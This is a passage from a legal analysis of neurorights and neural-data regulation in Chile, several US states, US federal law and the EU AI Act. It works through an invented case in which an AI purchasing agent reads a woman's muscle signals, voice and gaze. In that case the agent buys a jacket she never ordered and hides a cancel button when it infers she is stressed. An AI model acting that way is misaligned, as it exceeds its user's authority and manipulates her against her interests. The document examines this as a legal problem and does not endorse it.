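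The law is harder to apply when the agent hides the cancel button on Thursday, because a court might not regard a rearranged screen as a decision that significantly affects her. She has a right to object to processing that serves only direct marketing, which might cover the discount, but she would first have to know that the agent used her voice and gaze to time the offer. If a court classed her inferred stress as health data, the companies could not use it for this purpose even with her consent.

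### Does the amendment reach action on the person?

There is a good textual argument that the provision covers changing brain activity as well as reading it. Its second sentence protects both brain activity and the information that comes from it. If the senators had cared only about data, they would not have needed to mention the activity separately. A device can change the activity while leaving the information secret, for example by stimulating the brain with a current or playing sounds to a sleeper at chosen moments. The sentence also covers the use of technology "in persons", which describes an intervention at least as naturally as a recording. Zaror Miralles, Bordachar Benoit and Trigo Kramcsák quote a definition of neurotechnology that includes devices for manipulating neural systems as well as accessing them, so the idea was familiar in the debate.

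Without an implementing law, the claim that the constitutional paragraph covers brain stimulation remains only an argument. The one Supreme Court ruling dealt with recorded data and with permits to sell Insight, the recording device. Even if judges accept that the paragraph covers stimulation, they have no standard for telling a permissible sleep headband from an impermissible one. They could send the headband to the health authority, as they did with Insight, but the authority would have no specific rules to apply either.

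The argument also works better for some actions than for others. Electrical stimulation changes brain activity directly. Moving a cancel button changes what a person sees, as ordinary shop displays do, so she would have to rely on the broader duty to respect psychic integrity. Buying her a jacket she doesn't want is a mistaken action on her behalf and hardly a use of technology in her person. The table shows how far each source of law goes.

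| Stage | 2021 amendment | Emotiv ruling | Law 21.719, once in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Covers brain information; muscle signals uncertain | Official review before sale; deletion of Girardi's data | Requires a legal basis, and usually express consent if the data are sensitive |
| Inference | Only by interpretation | Not addressed | Covers profiling |
| Use | Only by interpretation | Separate consent for research | Limits some automated decisions, with broad exceptions |
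| Action | Arguable for stimulation, weak for purchases | Not addressed | Only if the action counts as such a decision |

Brazilian legislators have also taken up the idea. The state of Rio Grande do Sul wrote neurorights into its constitution in December 2023. A proposal introduced in Brazil's Senate the same year would add mental integrity and algorithmic transparency to the federal list of fundamental rights. Algorithmic transparency would go beyond the Chilean model, because it concerns how a system reaches its conclusions as well as what it records.

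### Are new neurorights needed?

Supporters of neurorights want legal protection for people's privacy, identity, agency and equality as neurotechnology develops. In *On the convenience of including neurorights in the Constitution*, López-Silva and Madrid describe the underlying fear that companies, hackers and foreign governments could exploit and manipulate the human mind. *Neuroderechos en Chile, entendido como el derecho a seguir siendo humanos* (2023) presents neurorights as a new generation of human rights, with equal access to the technology's benefits and limits on research.

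The amendment has had critics in Chile's law faculties from early on, including Pino Pino as well as Belisario and colleagues. Pino Pino's *Neuroderechos y dogmática constitucional* examines the paragraph in light of established constitutional doctrine. A basic objection to new rights of this kind is that existing rights suffice. Chile's constitution already protected psychic integrity and privacy, the two rights the Supreme Court found that Emotiv had violated. The rule on research consent came from an ordinary statute, and the requirement for the missing certificate came from customs law, so the court could have written much of its judgment without the amendment.

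Supporters of the amendment can point to the court's requirement that Insight undergo an official examination before sale, although the existing health rules required no authorization. The court imposed this requirement after treating the new paragraph as binding and stressing how private brain activity had always been. The amendment probably made the requirement easier to justify, though the court did not say that the older rights would have been insufficient.

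Critics can also object to singling out the brain. If software correctly infers from a woman's voice that she is anxious, she loses as much privacy as if it had used an EEG, and a constitution that protects her only from the EEG inference encourages companies to use microphones instead. The usual answer is that people have more control over their voices than over their neurons, though a tense voice isn't easy to control either. This answer is somewhat persuasive for implants, which can pick up traces of inner speech, and less so for consumer headsets, whose readings are rough.

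López-Silva and Madrid ask whether neurorights belong in a constitution or in ordinary law. A statute can define its terms, set penalties and be amended as devices change. A constitutional paragraph can do little of this, but a court can apply it when the legislature has not acted, which is how Girardi got his recordings deleted. A company planning to sell a brain-stimulating headband in Chile, however, knows that the constitution protects its customers' brain activity but has no statute that sets out what it must do.

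## What do the US neural-data laws require?

Colorado, California, Montana, Connecticut and Delaware have each added neural data to an existing privacy law, so most of a company's duties come from the older law. Chile instead started with a constitutional principle and still lacks the statute that would fill in the details.

Colorado's law, the first, began with Sean Pauzauskie, a hospital neurologist who noticed that anyone could buy the devices his epilepsy patients used online, where hospital privacy rules didn't apply. He proposed a law to Cathy Kipp, a state legislator, at a meeting for constituents, according to a KFF Health News article republished by The Colorado Sun. The Neurorights Foundation, an advocacy group where Pauzauskie is medical director, examined 30 companies selling neurotechnology online and found that 29 had access to customers' brain data without meaningful limits.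 The bill passed the state's two chambers by votes of 61 to 1 and 34 to 0, according to *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (Collins, 2026), the foundation's testimony to Vermont's legislature.

*State Neural Data Laws, Summer 2025* (Spivack and Victory, 2025) compares the first four of these laws. Delaware's governor signed the fifth, House Bill 380, on September 2, 2026. The table sets out all five.

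| | Colorado | California | Montana | Connecticut | Delaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Measured nervous-system activity that a device can process; part of "biological data" | Measured nervous-system activity | Data that neurotechnology captures, measured nervous-system activity, or data associated with neural activity | Measured activity of the central nervous system | "Neural data", as a category of sensitive data |
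| Peripheral nerves count? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Leaves out inferences from non-neural data? | No | Yes | Leaves out downstream physical effects | No | No; some inferences are themselves sensitive |
| Consent or opt-out | Consent | Right to limit use | Express consent | Consent, unless the processing is reasonably necessary | Consent, and the processing must be necessary and proportionate |
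| Sale or disclosure | Right to opt out | Right to limit disclosure | Separate express consent | Consent | Strict necessity, notice, consent and records |
| Enforcer | Attorney general and district attorneys | Privacy agency and attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| In force | August 7, 2024 | January 1, 2025 | October 1, 2025 | July 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

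These laws don't bind every company. Of the laws in California, Colorado, Connecticut and Delaware, only Connecticut's would cover a start-up that has $3 million in revenue, sells EEG headbands to 4,000 people in each state and never sells their data. Connecticut's law applies to any business that controls sensitive data, however few its customers. Colorado's generally applies only to organizations that process data on more than 100,000 people a year, and Delaware's threshold will be 10,000. California's applies to businesses with more than $25 million in revenue or a large trade in personal data. Montana's law has a different restriction, which comes from the statute it amends.

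### Where the definitions stop

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) lists "biological data" as sensitive data, and defines it as data from a person's body that someone uses or intends to use "for identification purposes". Neural data isn't listed separately, but the last sentence of the definition includes it in biological data. Victory (2025), in *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*, takes the condition about identification to cover neural data too. Companies don't currently identify people by their neural data, so Victory doubts that the law protects much of it.

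The last sentence could also mean that all neural data counts, whatever its use. The findings at the start of the act support this reading. They list neural data as a separate addition, with no condition about identification, and describe it as always containing information that may link it to a particular person. Courts usually give findings less weight than the operative text but consult them when that text is unclear. The narrow reading would also leave the country's first neural-data law with almost nothing to protect, which is a good reason to doubt that legislators intended it.

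California's *SB 1223* excludes information "inferred from nonneural information". Some such limit is needed to keep keystrokes out, a problem that Chile's amendment leaves to the courts. But the exclusion also covers information that people have good reason to want protected. Victory points out that software that infers an emotional state from heart rate, breathing, sweat and speech may reveal as much as a direct measurement of the nerves, or more. Morrison & Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute* (2025) notes that California did not define "nonneural information".

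California's older privacy law further restricts its special rules for sensitive data, which apply only when a business collects or processes the data to infer characteristics about a consumer. A company that uses EEG solely to move a cursor might therefore have no more duties for that EEG than for an email address. If it used the same recording to estimate the customer's mood, the special rules would apply.

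The Montana Legislature's *SB 163* (2025) defines nonneural information as the "downstream physical effects of neural activity" and gives pupil dilation, motor activity and breathing rate as examples. In Morrison & Foerster's example, a person wears an EEG headset during a memory test. The law covers the electrical signals from her brain but not her sweating, even if both show that she finds the test stressful.

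Montana's larger problem is that it amended a genetic privacy statute, whose duties apply only to organizations that sell genetic tests to consumers or that collect, use or analyze genetic data. As written, the law could exempt a headset company that never handles DNA, though Victory thinks the legislature may have kept this restriction by accident. Daniel Zolnikov, the senator who sponsored the bill, is unlikely to have wanted that exemption, since he told KFF Health News that he wanted "a very hard line in the sand" giving people complete rights over their neural data.

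Connecticut's law protects only information generated by measuring the central nervous system. This clearly includes data from EEG and brain implants, and it leaves out ordinary movement without a separate exclusion. Victory questions whether anyone can fully separate central from peripheral data, since the two systems constantly exchange signals. For most consumer devices, though, the sensor's position will probably determine whether the law covers their data.

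Delaware's amendment adds neural data to its sensitive categories and also treats some inferences as sensitive. The state's announcement, Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026), describes these as inferences "used to reveal or identify" a sensitive category. Ordinary data can therefore become sensitive because of what an inference reveals. This is nearly the reverse of California's approach, under which information can lose protection because of the kind of data that software inferred it from. If glasses recorded that a shopper kept looking at maternity clothes, and software concluded that she was pregnant, Delaware would treat that conclusion as sensitive even though no sensor had measured her nerves directly.

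The rule still depends on its list of categories, which includes pregnancy, health conditions, religion and sexual orientation but not wanting a jacket. It is unclear whether the list covers stress, since a passing moment of tension is not obviously a health condition.

### The wristband and the glasses in five states

Whether these laws cover the woman's wristband depends partly on whether sEMG counts as measuring nerve activity. The manufacturer could argue that it measures muscles and only infers what the nerves are doing. She could answer that the muscles' voltages follow the nerves' firing so closely that measuring one amounts to measuring the other. The industry's own language would support her argument, since Kaifosh and Reardon called Meta's wristband a "neuromotor interface".

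Her case is strongest in California, where the law covers data from the peripheral nervous system. She would still have to show that the exclusion for inferences from nonneural information doesn't apply. California's special rules also depend on whether the data is used to infer characteristics about her. On Monday the decoder recognized a pinch that she had learned as a command, which reveals little about her characteristics. When it scored her desire for the jacket at 0.82, it was estimating one of her preferences. The special rules are therefore much more likely to cover the jacket score than the pinch, although both relied on the same sensor.

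The wristband's muscle signals clearly fit Colorado's definition of neural data, but on the narrow reading the act covers them only if they are also used for identification. The manufacturer might add such a use for security, by checking the signals to confirm that the wearer is the band's owner before the agent pays. The act would then cover the data, though it would not cover data from an otherwise identical band without the check.

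Montana's law excludes motor activity, and a pinch fits that description fairly well. The manufacturer also presumably has no genetic data. Connecticut's law excludes the wristband because the device measures nerves and muscles in the arm. Whether Delaware's law covers it is uncertain. Baker Donelson's *The Delaware Effect* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes neural data as "brain activity measurements", which would exclude the wristband, but this is the firm's interpretation and a court might read the law more broadly.

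Gaze data is less likely than muscle signals to count as neural data, because an eye tracker records the eye's movement, not the activity of the nerves that caused it. Montana expressly excludes motor activity and pupil dilation, and California's exclusion probably leads to the same result. Connecticut's definition doesn't cover eye movements recorded by a camera either. In Colorado, eye data could be biological data, a category that includes measurements of bodily functions, but only if someone uses it for identification. Delaware's rule on inferences could protect gaze data, depending on what the company infers from it.

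The law is clearer for an EEG headband. If the woman wore one instead of the wristband, its recordings would be neural data in California and Connecticut, and almost certainly in Delaware. A company could reduce its legal duties in Connecticut by moving the sensor from her head to her arm, even if the agent bought the same jacket.

### What the laws limit after consent

In a July 2025 article in The Colorado Sun, Pauzauskie said that the laws of Colorado, California and Montana aim to protect neural data itself, not to regulate the algorithms or AI that might use it. He added that the two are hard to separate in practice, because AI finds the patterns that make brain data useful. Colorado's legislators noted in their findings that neurotechnology can "manipulate brain activity", but the duties they created concern the processing of data.

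Pauzauskie's description is mostly accurate, but a rule about data can restrict an AI system indirectly. A company cannot act on an inference if the law forbids processing the data for that purpose.

The existing *Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* requires consent to be a clear affirmative act that is specific and informed. Accepting broad terms of use does not count, nor does hovering over a piece of content. The companies therefore could not treat the six seconds she spent looking at the jacket as consent to process her data. Her acceptance of a default $150 spending limit doesn't look like specific consent either. But if she did properly consent to processing, the Act's definition of consent would not require the companies to ask again before each purchase.

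Delaware's amendment adds a more useful restriction. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*, a company that processes sensitive data must have consent and also show that the processing is reasonably necessary and proportionate to its disclosed purposes. For example, Baker Donelson says a food-delivery app would have to document why it needs a customer's precise location even after she has agreed to share it. Delaware applies a similar test to all personal data, so the device company could not avoid it by showing that muscle signals aren't neural.

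The effect on the purchasing agent depends on how the companies describe their purpose. If they told the woman that they use her muscle signals to carry out her commands, using the slight tension in her fingers to buy the jacket went beyond what that purpose required, because the tension was not a command. If they told her instead that the system anticipates what she wants and buys it for her, the same use is arguably necessary for that purpose. She could still object that it was disproportionate, but a company can avoid much of the difficulty by writing a broader notice in advance.

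Connecticut's limit may be weaker still. Spivack and Victory summarize its rule as requiring consent unless the processing is reasonably necessary for its intended purpose, and Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) describes it similarly. On that reading, a company whose product is meant to predict purchases from EEG could argue that it doesn't need consent to process the data, though it would still need the user's consent to sell it.

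California lets consumers direct a business to use their sensitive data only as necessary for services that an average consumer would reasonably expect. Few people who buy a gesture-control wristband would expect it to make purchases when their fingers tense, so this standard would help them more than one based on the company's own notice. But until consumers exercise this right, the company may use their data more widely if it gives the required notice, and they may not think to object before an unwanted purchase arrives.

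The device company also sends its scores to the company that operates the agent. The law may treat this differently from a sale because she asked for the combined service. Delaware's amendment still requires a contract that limits the recipient to specified purposes, along with reasonable checks on how it handles the data. If the contract allowed the second company to use only deliberate gestures, applying its 0.80 threshold to any inferred wish would breach the contract. But these rules don't require the companies to choose such narrow terms.

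Delaware's amended privacy law might restrict the agent more reliably through its rules on payment details than through its rules on bodily signals. The amendment also classifies financial account information as sensitive, and McDermott Will & Schulte's *Delaware joins the “fun,” amends state consumer privacy law* (2026) lists log-in details and payment card information as examples. The agent uses such details whenever it pays. The user could argue that charging her account for something she never ordered was not necessary for any purpose she had agreed to. The same argument would apply if the agent had misread a text message, which suggests that it has little to do with neural data.

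### Assessments and automated decisions

In a data-protection assessment, a company describes what it does with personal data and weighs the risks. Connecticut requires one for each processing activity that involves sensitive data. Delaware requires them from companies that process data on at least 50,000 consumers. An assessment can make engineers and lawyers consider a problem before a product goes on sale, and an attorney general can later use it as evidence of what the company knew.

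Baker Donelson writes that for some kinds of profiling, Delaware's assessments must also include performance metrics and a plan for monitoring the system in use. These assessments would be the natural place to record a false-activation rate. But McDermott Will & Schulte ties the special risk assessment to automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which Delaware defines as decisions to provide or deny things such as loans, housing, insurance, jobs, health care and essential goods. Buying a jacket is not on the list, and the same limit keeps her from using Delaware's right to opt out of profiling for automated decisions, even though the amendment extends that right to decisions in which a human takes part.

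These assessment rules do not set a maximum error rate. In the earlier calculation, 13% of a wristband's actions were unintended. A company could record that figure, explain why it thinks the benefits outweigh the risks, and keep selling the product without adding a confirmation step. An attorney general might challenge its reasoning, but the figure alone would not break any rule.

The laws are even harder to apply to what happened on Thursday, when the agent hid the cancel button. Delaware's statute defines a "dark pattern" as an interface that substantially impairs a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice, and hiding the button fits that definition well. But the statute uses the term to define consent, so an agreement obtained through a dark pattern doesn't authorize the processing of data. The definition doesn't make it unlawful to use a dark pattern to keep someone subscribed.

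She would have better tools for finding out what happened. Delaware's amended right of access includes inferences a company has drawn from personal data, so she could request the score of 0.82 and the inference that she was stressed, which could help her show that she had not pinched. She would receive them only after the purchase, and the existing statute gives a company 45 days to answer, with a possible 45-day extension.

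None of the five laws requires a system to confirm a purchase or prohibits it from changing a person's surroundings in response to her signals, so Pauzauskie's description is accurate for actions a system takes. The Delaware and California laws go a little further than he suggested because they limit how companies use the data.

Public officials mostly enforce these laws. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explains that in California, a dedicated privacy agency brings administrative cases and the attorney general can sue for civil penalties. Baker Donelson notes that Delaware's law gives individuals no right to sue. Connecticut's provisions have applied only since July, and Delaware's start in January 2027, so officials in those states have had little or no time to bring cases that would settle what "neural data" means.

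### The bills of 2026

Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) surveyed the year's neural-data bills in February and found that legislators had not agreed on a definition of neural data. In July, Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* counted five enacted laws, including one that Vermont passed this year. Delaware's bill was still awaiting a signature.

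Delaware's bill was of the most common type, which adds neural data to an existing privacy statute. Another type regulates the companies that supply BCIs. California's SB 44 would have governed how these companies use the neural data they collect. In May 2025, a Senate committee voted 7 to 0 to send it to the suspense file, a holding list for bills with budget costs. The bill failed on February 2, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB44*. Even if it had passed, it probably would not have covered the wristband, because the California Legislature's *SB 44* defined a BCI as a system for direct communication and control between a person's brain and an external device.

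A third type of measure addresses particular uses or effects of the technology. Examples include Vermont's Act 101 and California's AB 1883, which concerns neural data in workplace surveillance. Morrison & Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026) covers AB 1883.

The bills also differ in who could enforce them. Morrison & Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* reports that some rely on state regulators and civil penalties, while others would let individuals sue for statutory damages, a sum fixed by law that a person can claim without proving her loss. If a purchasing agent buys someone an unwanted $140 jacket, an attorney general is unlikely to investigate, and a lawsuit to recover the $140 isn't worth its cost. Statutory damages could make a lawsuit worthwhile, particularly if thousands of customers sued together.

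Illinois legislators introduced SB 2994 and HB 5179 this year. In July, Pluribus News did not count Illinois among the states with a neural-data law, and neither bill appears to have passed since.

Congress could override much of this state legislation. EPIC's *Delaware Expands Privacy Law, Charting Path for Other States* (2026) warns that a proposed federal privacy law, the SECURE Data Act, would prevent states from enacting stronger protections as technology changes. EPIC is a privacy group that testified for Delaware's bill, so it is not neutral, but its concern is practical because states have so far written the specific rules on neural data. Some academics want a different approach. Solove's *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (2026) argues that protecting neural data as a category is insufficient.

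### Federal law

The main federal health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), binds health-care providers, insurers and the companies that handle records for them. It protects an EEG that a hospital records, but generally not one that a consumer company records with a headband and stores in an app, which is the gap that Pauzauskie noticed. The woman bought her wristband and glasses from a technology company, so HIPAA would not help her even if the signals revealed a neurological illness.

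The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has wider powers. Antonopoulos writes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the FTC's authority over unfair or deceptive practices can cover the collection, use and sharing of neural data. This authority applies whether or not a signal comes from a nerve, and it extends to what a company does with its products. If the companies promised that the agent would buy only on command, and it bought the jacket because her fingers tensed, the FTC could call the promise deceptive.

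Without such a promise, the FTC would have to show that the practice was unfair. That requires a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. A $140 charge is small, but small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury. The companies would reply that she could have lowered the spending limit or returned the jacket. The outcome would depend partly on how clearly the companies explained the setting and how often the agent made mistakes.

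Antonopoulos points out that deciding cases one at a time limits the FTC, and that the agency cannot directly regulate medical devices, which the Food and Drug Administration oversees. The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule probably also applies to some neural data. It requires certain companies outside HIPAA to tell people when a breach exposes their health records, but it would not address an unwanted purchase.

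In April 2025, several Democratic senators asked the FTC to investigate whether companies were exploiting consumers' brain data. An FTC spokesperson confirmed to KFF Health News that the agency had received the letter but had no further comment. That September, Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey proposed the Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act, or MIND Act. It would direct the FTC to study neural data and related signals that can reveal mental states, such as eye movements and heart rate, and to recommend rules to Congress. The bill itself would not require a company to obtain consent or to stop its AI agent from making a purchase, so later rules or legislation would have to impose those duties.

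## What does the EU AI Act say about systems that read emotions or intentions?

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, regulates AI systems by their purpose, whereas the US neural-data laws regulate companies by the data they hold. The Act bans some uses outright, requires testing, documentation and human oversight for a larger group of high-risk systems, and makes companies tell people about certain kinds of AI. Most of these duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, or on the deployer, which uses it professionally. Foreign companies that sell in the EU must also comply, so the Act would apply to both companies in the invented example if the woman lived in Portugal.

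The Act has no category for neural data. The nearest one is the "emotion recognition system", which Article 3(39) defines as AI for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from people's biometric data. Despite its name, the category includes software that works out what someone means to do. Whether it includes a brain implant that types sentences depends on how broadly "intentions" is interpreted.

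### Biometric data that need not identify anyone

The Act defines biometric data as personal data that come from "specific technical processing" of a person's physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics. Unlike Chile's new data law, it doesn't require the data to identify the person.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) gives the fullest official explanation of these terms. Its examples of biometric sources include eye tracking, heartbeats, EEG, voice, gait and typing rhythm. Surface electromyography isn't among them, but the electrical activity of a muscle is plainly a physiological characteristic. Unlike in Connecticut, it makes no difference here whether the nerves of the arm count as part of the nervous system.

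The content of written text is not biometric data, so the definition doesn't cover software that judges a writer's mood from her words, though it does cover software that judges it from how she types. By the same logic, when the shopper murmurs "nice" at the jacket, her tone is biometric data but the word itself arguably isn't.

Recital 14 of the AI Act could exclude many emotion recognition systems from the Act if a court followed it strictly. (Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, which courts use to interpret its articles.) It says that the Act's term "biometric data" should be read in the light of the same term in the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. The GDPR limits biometric data to data that allow or confirm unique identification, but software can classify a scowl without identifying the person. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points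 out that the Commission seems to have disregarded this recital. A court would probably hesitate to apply the recital so strictly, since the legislature left the GDPR's condition out of the Act's definition.

### Emotions, physical states and gestures

Recital 18's examples of emotions include happiness, anger, embarrassment and amusement. The European Commission reads the list broadly and warns companies against relabeling emotions, so it treats a system that detects an "angry attitude" as one that detects an emotion.

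The recital also excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from the definition of emotion, so a system that detects a tired driver and suggests a break is not an emotion recognition system. It also excludes software that merely detects readily apparent expressions, gestures or movements, such as a program that counts how often a broadcaster's newsreaders smile. This second exclusion no longer applies if the software infers from the smiles that a newsreader is happy.

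Stress is hard to classify as either a feeling or a physical state. The Commission treats measuring employees' anxiety from their stress levels as emotion recognition, but a heart-rate sensor cannot distinguish anxiety from exertion. A watchmaker could therefore avoid the definition by selling a measurement as "physical strain" when the same measurement, sold as "anxiety", would fall within it. According to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, draft Commission guidelines classify smartwatch AI as high-risk when it detects feelings while tracking data such as heart rate.

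The decoder was almost certainly recognizing an emotion on Thursday, when it inferred from the woman's voice and gaze that she was stressed and undecided. The jacket is a slightly harder case, because "wants this item" describes a desire, which is neither an emotion on the recital's list nor an intention to buy. But the definition depends on the system's purpose, and the second company used the score to decide that she meant to buy, so it would struggle to argue that the system wasn't inferring an intention.

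### The ban at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 44 cites the weak scientific basis of such systems and the imbalance of power between employers and workers or schools and students. An employee is less free than a shopper to avoid such a system, because leaving may mean losing her salary.

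The European Commission interprets both settings broadly. A workplace can be a shop, a car or a virtual space, and the ban covers job applicants. The ban stops a call center from tracking anger in its employees' voices, but not in its customers' voices. An employer may use emotion recognition to train staff if the results are not shared with the personnel department and do not affect the working relationship.

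For education, the Commission gives the example of a language-learning app that reads emotions. Someone may use it at home, but a school may not require it. The same rule would probably apply to NeuroChat, the tutor that tracks a learner's engagement by EEG, because the Commission says that institutions may not use emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention.

The medical exception is narrow. The Commission takes therapeutic uses to mean uses of medical devices with a CE mark, the maker's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. Systems designed to monitor general well-being or detect burnout don't qualify. The safety exception covers the protection of life and health, but not property. An employer may measure the stress of a worker who handles dangerous chemicals if a lapse could harm people, but may not use the readings to assess the worker's performance.

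The woman in the example shops for herself, so this ban doesn't protect her. If her employer gave her the same glasses to order office supplies, reading her stress would be illegal.

### Does the ban extend to intentions?

The definition of an emotion recognition system mentions "emotions or intentions", but the ban in Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum considers the law unclear on cases such as software that infers from an employee's face in video calls that she plans to resign, and says that the guidelines seem to focus solely on emotions. The law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act unpacked #25* (2025), reads paragraph 245 of the guidelines as extending the ban to intentions.

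Freshfields is right about the guidelines. In paragraph 245, the European Commission says the ban includes systems "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions". Two later paragraphs, which apply the gesture exclusion and call for a wide reading, also mention both emotions and intentions. In one of the Commission's examples, a supermarket may use cameras to conclude that a customer is about to commit a robbery, provided it ensures it isn't tracking employees. That condition would make little sense if the ban never covered intentions.

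However, the Commission offers little reasoning to support its conclusion. Paragraph 245 first observes that inferring something generally presupposes identifying it. That explains why the ban covers both identifying and inferring, but not why it should cover intentions as well as emotions. The other argument is that the ban should have a similar scope to the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. The Commission relies on this argument to limit the ban to biometric data, which is one part of the Act's definition of emotion recognition, so it is fair to say that it should also adopt the part that covers intentions.

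However, the legislature included "intentions" in one article and left it out of another, and courts often treat such an omission as deliberate. The Commission itself says elsewhere in the guidelines that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, because violations carry the Act's highest fines.

The guidelines also don't bind anyone, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) records that the February 2025 text was a draft, which the Commission adopted that July. Regulators will probably still follow the guidelines. The Dutch data protection authority already reads the ban as covering intentions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. But an employer fined for software that inferred intentions but not emotions would have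 a good argument on appeal. Even if the employer won, the software would still be high-risk, because that category uses the definition that includes intentions.

### High-risk status everywhere else

Annex III of the Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use of AI. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) repeats the doubts in recital 44 about the scientific basis of emotion recognition, and adds that an AI companion that reads feelings from voice or video calls may qualify as high-risk.

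Some duties on high-risk systems are directly relevant to false activations. According to the text of the Act in Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI Act & UK AI Principles Navigator*, Article 9 requires a provider to test its system against metrics and probability thresholds that it defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

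Under the threshold rule given earlier, the agent's 0.80 setting is right if a mistaken purchase does four times as much harm as a correct one does good. The company would need some reason to believe that, and a regulator could ask for it. This goes further than Delaware's assessments, but the Act, like Delaware, sets no maximum error rate.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting its output out of habit, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

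Human oversight under the Act doesn't require someone to approve each action. The Act requires two people to confirm a result before a deployer acts on it only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, and even then there are exceptions. An employee who watched a dashboard of several thousand agents and could halt any of them might therefore satisfy Article 14, but the jacket would still arrive. The company could instead make the woman the overseer by asking her to confirm purchases. That would work for the jacket but not on Thursday, because she cannot oversee a system that is rearranging her screen without her knowledge.

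A provider might try to avoid high-risk status through Article 6(3), which exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that a provider must document why its system qualifies before selling it, that adding human oversight is not enough to qualify, and that systems that profile people cannot use the exemption. A system that scores someone's desire for a jacket is clearly profiling that person, so it would not be exempt.

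Splitting the product between two companies probably wouldn't help either. Hogan Lovells reports that the draft guidelines treat AI components as one system if together they materially influence a decision. Under the draft, a general-purpose system can also become high-risk if its documentation doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. The company behind the agent would therefore have to rule out emotional signals as an input clearly and everywhere, which is difficult if its marketing advertises an assistant that knows what customers want. In *Intentionality Unlocked*, the European Partnership for Democracy expects the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

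### Telling people that the system is running

Article 50(3) requires deployers of an emotion recognition system to tell the people exposed to it that it is operating. In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) published final guidelines on this duty. The notice must be clear and accessible and come no later than a person's first exposure to the system. One acceptable form is a message before a computer game starts, telling the player that the game records her face to capture her emotions.

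A single screen during setup would therefore probably be enough notice for the woman with the glasses. At least under the AI Act, the screen would not have to explain why the system reads her emotions. Article 50(3) also doesn't require another notice when the system acts on what it found, so she could know that her glasses estimate her mood without knowing that this was why the cancel button had moved. However, the Commission stresses that notice doesn't make an otherwise unlawful use lawful.

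It is also unclear who owes her the notice. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so she isn't one, but the company that runs the agent as a service probably is. If all the software ran on her own glasses and no company operated it, the duty might not fall on anyone.

### Which date applies

The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which postponed them. According to its recitals, technical standards and the national bodies meant to supervise and assess these systems were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

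According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new deadline is December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems under Annex III, including biometric ones, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation.

| Rule | What it requires or forbids | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) | Forbids harmful manipulation | February 2, 2025 |
| Article 5(1)(f) | Forbids inferring emotions at work and in education | February 2, 2025 |
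| Article 50(3) | Notice of emotion recognition | August 2, 2026 |
| Annex III | Testing, documentation and oversight for emotion recognition | December 2, 2027 |
| Article 6(1) | The same duties for AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

The December 2027 date applies to the wristband and glasses because their decoder infers emotions and intentions, which makes it high-risk. The later date matters mainly for products such as implants that are medical devices. The new regulation also makes an ordinary wearable less likely to become high-risk by the product route. It narrows the term "safety component", and its recitals exclude AI that only assists users or makes a product more convenient, even inside a regulated product.

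Systems on the market before the deadline have a grace period until their makers significantly change the design, so a company with a mood-reading wearable has a reason to launch it by November 2027. For the next year, the companies in the example must tell the woman that they read her emotions, but they do not yet have to follow the Act's rules on testing how well they do it.

National authorities have been able to enforce the Act's bans since August 2, 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes enforcement as highly fragmented. Anyone who thinks a company has broken the Act may complain to their national authority, which costs much less than suing over a small loss.

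### Is a pinch an intention?

On Monday the woman pinched her fingers to buy running shoes, and the wristband's decoder detected her intention to buy from biometric data. Under a literal reading of the Act, this is "identifying or inferring" an intention, so the wristband is an emotion recognition system even if it never estimates a mood.

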